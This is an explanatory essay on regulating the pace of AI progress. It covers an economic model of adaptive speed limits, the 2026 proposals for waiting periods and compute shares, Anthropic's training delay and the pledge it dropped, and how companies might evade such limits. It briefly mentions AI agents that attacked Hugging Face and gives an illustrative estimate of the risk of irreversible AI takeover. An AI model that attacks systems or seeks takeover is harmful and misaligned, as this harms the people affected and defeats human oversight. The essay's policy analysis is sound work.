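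In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cybersecurity, its first model with that rating. The model's ECI of 155.9 was only about 2 points above GPT-5.2's, and roughly two thirds of each model's interval overlaps with the other's. But OpenAI chose the rating as a precaution, so it doesn't show that hacking ability had jumped. Even a steady rise in ability can look sudden when it crosses a threshold, because the label changes. By September, GPT-6 Astra had crossed the next threshold, "critical".

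Despite these cases, a rising general score is a good reason to expect that some dangerous abilities are improving, including ones nobody has thought of yet. But it is a poor way to decide how often to test for the known ones. Fable 5's interval on the ECI runs from 158.2 to 169.2, about twice the gain in ECI score over which the success rate in the Firefox test rose from under 1%. A developer that waited for a clear rise in the general score before testing for hacking could miss that change entirely, so it should run the hacking test on every new model, including those it plans to use only internally.

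## Limits on the level and speed of AI progress

Even with a perfect measure of capability, a regulator would have to decide where to set a cap and how quickly to raise it. The company building the technology usually knows more about its dangers, and may profit from playing them down. In *Technology Speed Limits*, the economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) work out what a regulator should do when it doesn't know what the company knows or how the company will learn more. They recommend an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the technology's level that the regulator moves as time passes and evidence arrives.

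### A company that knows more than its regulator

In this model, a company chooses a level of technology in each period, such as the number of people using a system. It can raise the level but never lower it. The technology is either beneficial or harmful, and a higher level increases whichever effect it has. Both sides learn by doing and by waiting, whereas earlier models of AI adoption mostly included only one. The two kinds of learning can also depend on each other, since a side effect might appear only after many people have used a system for a long time.

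The company always knows at least as much as the regulator. It also takes more risk than society would, because it captures more of the gains or bears less of the harm. Formally, its payoff is an increasing convex function of society's payoff, so it gives gains more weight relative to losses than society does.

Suppose a company can run a system at a scale of 0, 1 or 10 in each of two periods. The system has a 0.3 probability of being harmful. In each period, society gains 1 per unit of scale if the system is safe and loses 3 per unit if it is harmful. The company gains the same amount if the system is safe but loses only 1 per unit if it is harmful. Once the system has run for one period at any scale above zero, everyone knows whether it is safe.

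| Scale in the first period | Scale in the second period | Average result for society | Average result for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | −4 | 8 |
| 1 | 10 if safe, 1 if harmful | 5.9 | 7.1 |

Without a rule, the company would go straight to a scale of 10, and society would lose 4 on average. A regulator that chose the scale itself would start at 1. The adaptive speed limit implements that plan by capping the scale at 1 in the first period, then raising the cap to 10 if the system proves safe and keeping it at 1 if it doesn't. The company may choose any scale up to the cap without paying a tax.

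This is a series of level caps, one for each date. It differs slightly from a limit on monthly growth because a company that stayed well below the first cap may jump all the way to the second.

### Why no other rule guarantees more

Koh and Sanguanmoo's first theorem is that no system of taxes, subsidies and bans guarantees society a better result, whatever the company privately knows. The argument has three steps:

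1. The company might know exactly what the regulator knows. In that case, no rule can do better for society than the regulator's own plan, which is worth 5.9 here. So no rule can *guarantee* more than 5.9.
2. If the company goes as fast as the limit allows, it carries out the regulator's plan, and society gets 5.9.
3. If the company goes more slowly, it must have bad news or expect that it might get some. Because it worries less about harm than society does, anything that makes it hold back is at least as good a reason for society. Going slower therefore never makes society worse off on average.

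For example, suppose the company secretly knows from the start whether its system is safe. A harmful system would lose the company money at any scale, so the company never launches one, and society's average result rises from 5.9 to 7.7.

This guarantee means giving up some of the benefit from safe systems. If the regulator could trust a company that knew its system was safe, it would let the company go straight to 10, and society would get 14 on average instead of 7.7. But a company that is only slightly too optimistic would make the same request, and the limit that protects society from that company also holds back the one that is right.

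The third step fails if the company is *more* cautious than society, perhaps because it fears lawsuits over harms that the benefits would outweigh. It could then go too slowly, and a cap would not speed it up.

### Why the regulator would keep to it

Governments often announce a rule and later find a reason to change it. If companies expect this, they may behave differently from the start, for example by rushing ahead before the rule tightens. Koh and Sanguanmoo call a rule time-consistent if, whatever has happened so far, the regulator can't replace the rest of it with something that is never worse for society and sometimes better. Their second theorem is that the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent rule that gives the best guarantee against every possible kind of learning and company payoff. (The proof assumes a finite number of technology levels.)

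Suppose the regulator in the example keeps the same caps but also pays the company 3 for reaching a scale of 1. A company that knows its system is harmful would normally lose 2 by running it, but with the payment it would go ahead. The guarantee is still 5.9, but society no longer gets the 7.7 that came from the company's restraint. The regulator would therefore want to cancel the payment before the company acted on it.

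A tax has the opposite problem. If the company had to pay 8 to reach a scale of 1 but expected to earn only 7.1, it would stay at zero unless it had private good news. Society could then end up with nothing, so the tax doesn't give the best guarantee.

The speed limit avoids both problems because the cap at each date is the one the regulator would choose with its current knowledge. But the theorem assumes that the regulator always wants what is best for society. A real agency might relax a limit because companies lobby it or a new government takes office.

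### The fixed quota in the earlier paper

*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) studies a company that learns only by doing. The best worst-case rule is a fixed fee to take part, no further tax on development, and a hard quota on its level. Because the regulator also values the money from the fee, the quota maximises the sum of the company's and the regulator's expected payoffs, so it lies between the levels each would choose alone. If the regulator learns as the technology develops, it should raise or lower the quota accordingly. The 2026 paper leaves out the fee and adds time, so there is a separate cap for each date.

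The earlier paper is clearer about what can go wrong without a quota. Suppose a company gains 1 per unit of scale if its technology is safe and loses 1 if it is harmful. It will keep expanding as long as it thinks safety is more likely than harm, even if it puts the chance of safety at only 51%. Society has the same gains and losses, plus a further loss equal to the square of the scale if the technology is harmful. At those odds, society's expected loss is about 49 at a scale of 10 and about 4,900 at a scale of 100.

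In the worst case, the company learns gradually, and each increase in scale without a disaster makes it just confident enough to continue. A tax proportional to scale doesn't prevent this, because slightly stronger optimism is enough to outweigh the tax. A tax that rises steeply enough can work, but then it acts much like a quota.

Koh and Sanguanmoo compare their quota to a regulatory sandbox, which lets companies test products on a limited scale without meeting every normal requirement. Regulators in more than 50 jurisdictions had set up sandboxes for financial technology by 2020, and the EU's AI Act requires member states to set them up for AI.

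### One level that the regulator can see

Both papers assume that a technology has a single level and that the regulator can observe it. The earlier one suggests that the level for AI could be the computing power used in training. But no scale for measuring AI capability covers every way a model can improve.

An improvement that the regulator doesn't measure weakens the guarantee. In the two-period example, if the company obeys the first cap of 1 but makes its system three times as powerful in this way, the benefits and harms match a scale of 3. If 10 is still the highest effective scale, society's average result falls from 5.9 to 3.7. If the hidden improvement is tenfold, society loses 4, as it would with no limit.

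The model also has only one company, so it can't show what happens if the regulator slows that company down while a competitor in another country continues. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where to set the limits, who should decide, and how to enforce them. The people who proposed limits on AI progress in 2026 had to deal with all three questions.

### What the proposals of 2026 would limit

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on companies to improve their models more slowly. He gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026): AI has begun to speed up its own development, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face might have caused a catastrophe if they had been more capable. He asks companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress", with outside evaluators working inside each company. He also wants governments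 to seek an agreement with authoritarian countries.

His case depends on what researchers can learn by waiting. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He thinks researchers can now learn a great deal from existing models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Koh and Sanguanmoo likewise say the 2023 open letter calling for a pause was premature in hindsight, because further scaling taught people a lot without causing significant harm.

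On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed principles for a law. One would make companies wait before using a new model to improve future ones. In a passage quoted in Lifland's (2026) *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Amodei suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, for models with "significantly greater capabilities". According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the law would exempt safety work and cover only companies at the frontier. Another principle would let regulators block models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. Amodei gives no values for these thresholds.

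OpenAI's Pachocki would base common limits partly on log-perplexity. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who also lead OpenAI, have called for "evolving limits", which suggests something closer to an adaptive cap than a fixed one.

The AI Futures Project suggests limiting the computing power that companies use to make their models more capable. Companies would have to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for improving models. They would also have to publish the results and most of the code from their safety research, to stop them from relabelling other work as safety research. A company that used the safety share to improve its models would pay the full cost of work that benefits its competitors.

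| Proposal | What it limits | Measure | What lifts the limit | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, September | Rate of unchecked progress | Common standards that companies still have to agree | Enough time to make models safe, as evaluators confirm | Companies, with government support |
| Amodei, November: waiting period | Use of a new model to improve later ones | Days | 60 to 90 days, or longer if an agency decides | Government |
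| Amodei, November: thresholds | Training and deployment | Capability | Matching improvements in safety and security | Government |
| Pachocki | Model capability | Log-perplexity, in part | Not settled | Not settled |
| AI Futures Project | Computing power for capability research | Share of total computing power | Government adjusts the shares as it measures capability | Government, with outside auditors |

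The two main measures for setting limits are computing power and a threshold based on capability and safety. Auditors can count computing power fairly objectively, but limiting a company to a fixed share slows it whether or not its models are safe. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that such a rule gains most of its extra time while models are relatively weak, when the time is least useful. A threshold based on capability and safety can restrain dangerous models specifically, but someone has to judge how safe the models are.

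The AI Futures Project has also considered limiting risk directly, which it regards as the ideal if assessors are competent. In its illustration, each of three companies is allowed to run a 1% risk of irreversible AI takeover per month, which adds up to about a 40% chance of takeover over 17 months (1 − 0.97¹⁷ ≈ 0.4). The group calls this threshold enormously high, but its illustration puts the chance of takeover at 75% if the companies go at full speed.

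### How much time a waiting period gains

Making each new AI model wait before it helps build the next would slow development most when AI is speeding it up most. Suppose four successive models would take 120, 60, 30 and 15 days to build, a total of 225 days, because each helps build the next. If each of the first three had to wait 75 days before helping, and no other work took place in the meantime, the total would double to 450 days. The time between the first two models would slightly more than double, from 60 to 135 days, but the time between the last two would increase sixfold, from 15 to 90 days.

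The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could go on working with older models. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, estimated the delays with the group's forecasting model:

| Waiting period | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

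These estimates are medians with wide uncertainty. The estimate for the longer period also assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous. He supports a waiting period but wants a longer one. The AI Futures Project has suggested that companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. The public would then probably have access to a new model before its developer used it to build the next one, giving outsiders a chance to notice problems.

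A waiting period restricts how soon a model can help with research. Unlike a step cap, it does not limit how much better the model's successor can be, so a single successor could still be far more capable than any model people have studied.

### Anthropic's delay and the pledge it dropped

Anthropic itself adopted a shorter waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model to research how to make later models more capable, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

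Anthropic also postponed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that no safety incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if safety and security haven't improved enough by January. The company moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

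Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. According to Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*, he says smaller-scale work continues and will let Anthropic recover some, but far from all, of the lost time. Lifland calculates that the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, a figure he thinks is slightly too low. The two men are measuring different things, since a company can lose ground to its competitors even if the technology as a whole arrives at almost the same time.

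Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or can confirm the new one. It adds that the company's October stock market prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors. This is some evidence that the delay is real, because a false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences. The 14-day rule is harder to check, since Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work.

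Anthropic's record gives another reason for doubt. The company had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The promise therefore no longer applies when competitors are close, which is when pausing would hurt the company most.

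Koh and Sanguanmoo's second theorem gives a reason to expect this. A regulator shares society's interests, so it keeps to a limit that serves them. A company that limits itself has different interests, so it will be tempted to move the limit whenever they conflict with society's. Voluntary limits still have some value, since Anthropic postponed a training run nine months after dropping the promise. But it describes its new measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, and Amodei wants the law to require similar measures of every frontier company.

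### Competitors and China

The most common objection to slowing down is that others won't. Google launched four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. A law would make all American competitors wait, but it wouldn't bind Chinese companies, which Amodei thinks are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind.

Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay AI that can do nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. If Chinese companies kept their present pace, this delay would use up roughly 30% to 80% of the US lead. The United States could probably adopt one such measure without losing its lead, but not several.

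If American companies slowed down, though, Chinese companies might slow down too. The AI Futures Project argues that they would have less to copy, because they learn from American models by training on their answers and stealing their methods. Amodei wants to protect the American lead through tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment and stronger measures against theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this lead is larger than Amodei suggests, which would leave more room for caution (*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

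Lifland agrees that the United States can slow down somewhat by itself but thinks making the risk very small would take many years. No lead is that long, so he wants American companies to pause as soon as possible while the government tries to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would have the companies resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. Much of this disagreement is about how hard it is to make very capable AI safe. If one or two years of extra work are enough, a national limit might provide that time, but if it takes ten, only an international limit could.

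The first political reactions were discouraging. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's development. The two governments have since agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. This falls far short of a limit, but it could help if they ever negotiate one.

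### Rules that favour established companies

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that large AI companies can afford many lawyers and will help write rules that keep others out. He also complains that Amodei, who says a lot about controlling AI, says nothing about controlling the officials who could shut it down. Amodei does ask for a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary decisions.

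Amodei's law would exempt smaller companies, which answers part of the first complaint. But a small company would have to start complying just as it became a serious competitor. How much this would slow the company depends on the type of limit. If each new model is measured against the best one already in use anywhere, a company that is catching up could deploy its new models immediately, and the waiting period would mainly slow the leaders. If each new model is measured against the company's own previous model, every company has to wait. A rule that leaves every company 5% of its computing power for capability research would preserve existing advantages, because a company with ten times as much computing power would still have ten times as much for research.

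The complaint about officials is harder to answer. The US government already used this kind of power in 2026, when it forced Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models. The AI Futures Project notes that officials would struggle to use a uniform limit on computing power against a company they disliked, but could more easily abuse a judgement about whether a model is safe enough. The trade-off is that the limits that follow danger most closely also depend most on someone's discretion.

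### Progress that escapes the limit

Companies could also obey a limit and still make nearly the same progress. If significantly better models had to wait before release, a developer could release a series of small updates, each too minor to trigger the wait. It could describe capability research as safety research. Under a limit on computing power, it could pay another firm to generate training data, or train on the work its models do for customers.

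The AI Futures Project would ban both practices, give auditors extensive access to the companies, and protect whistleblowers. It would start the safety share at 5% of computing power and raise it to 25% only if the work seemed to produce safety research without too much progress in capability. Computing power is easier to count than capability, but regular capability tests would show whether the limits were working, so the government could tighten them if models still improved too fast.

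All this depends on how much auditors can see. Mowshowitz says that AI companies have given evaluators some access but not full employee access, partly to protect trade secrets. He also worries that companies could write risk reports that satisfy the law without revealing much. Harsh penalties would help only if someone could detect violations.

### Build-up behind a limit

A limit can also lead to faster progress once it is lifted, because companies can still buy chips, collect data and improve their methods while a government forbids large training runs. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this problem even for a complete pause, during which companies might prepare data in advance and people would keep finding ways to run models more efficiently.

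Suppose the largest training run companies can carry out grows by 10% a month. Without a limit, a company that trains a model every three months makes each run about a third larger than the last. After a one-year ban, the first new run could be more than three times as large as the last one before the ban. People would then have to deal with a year's progress at once, and what they had learned from the old model might be a poor guide to the new one.

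The year would still be useful if researchers spent it making AI safer, and the government could lift the ban gradually. But lifting it gradually could take years. If companies' resources kept growing by 10% a month, a step cap of one third every three months would only keep pace with that growth and would never clear the backlog. With a step cap of one half, clearing the backlog would take about ten steps, or two and a half years.

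An adaptive speed limit can permit large jumps too. In the two-period example, the cap rises from 1 to 10 as soon as the first period shows that the system is safe. This jump is correct in the example because the system is equally safe at every scale. If a system could be safe at 1 and dangerous at 10, the regulator should raise the cap in smaller steps and test the system at each one.
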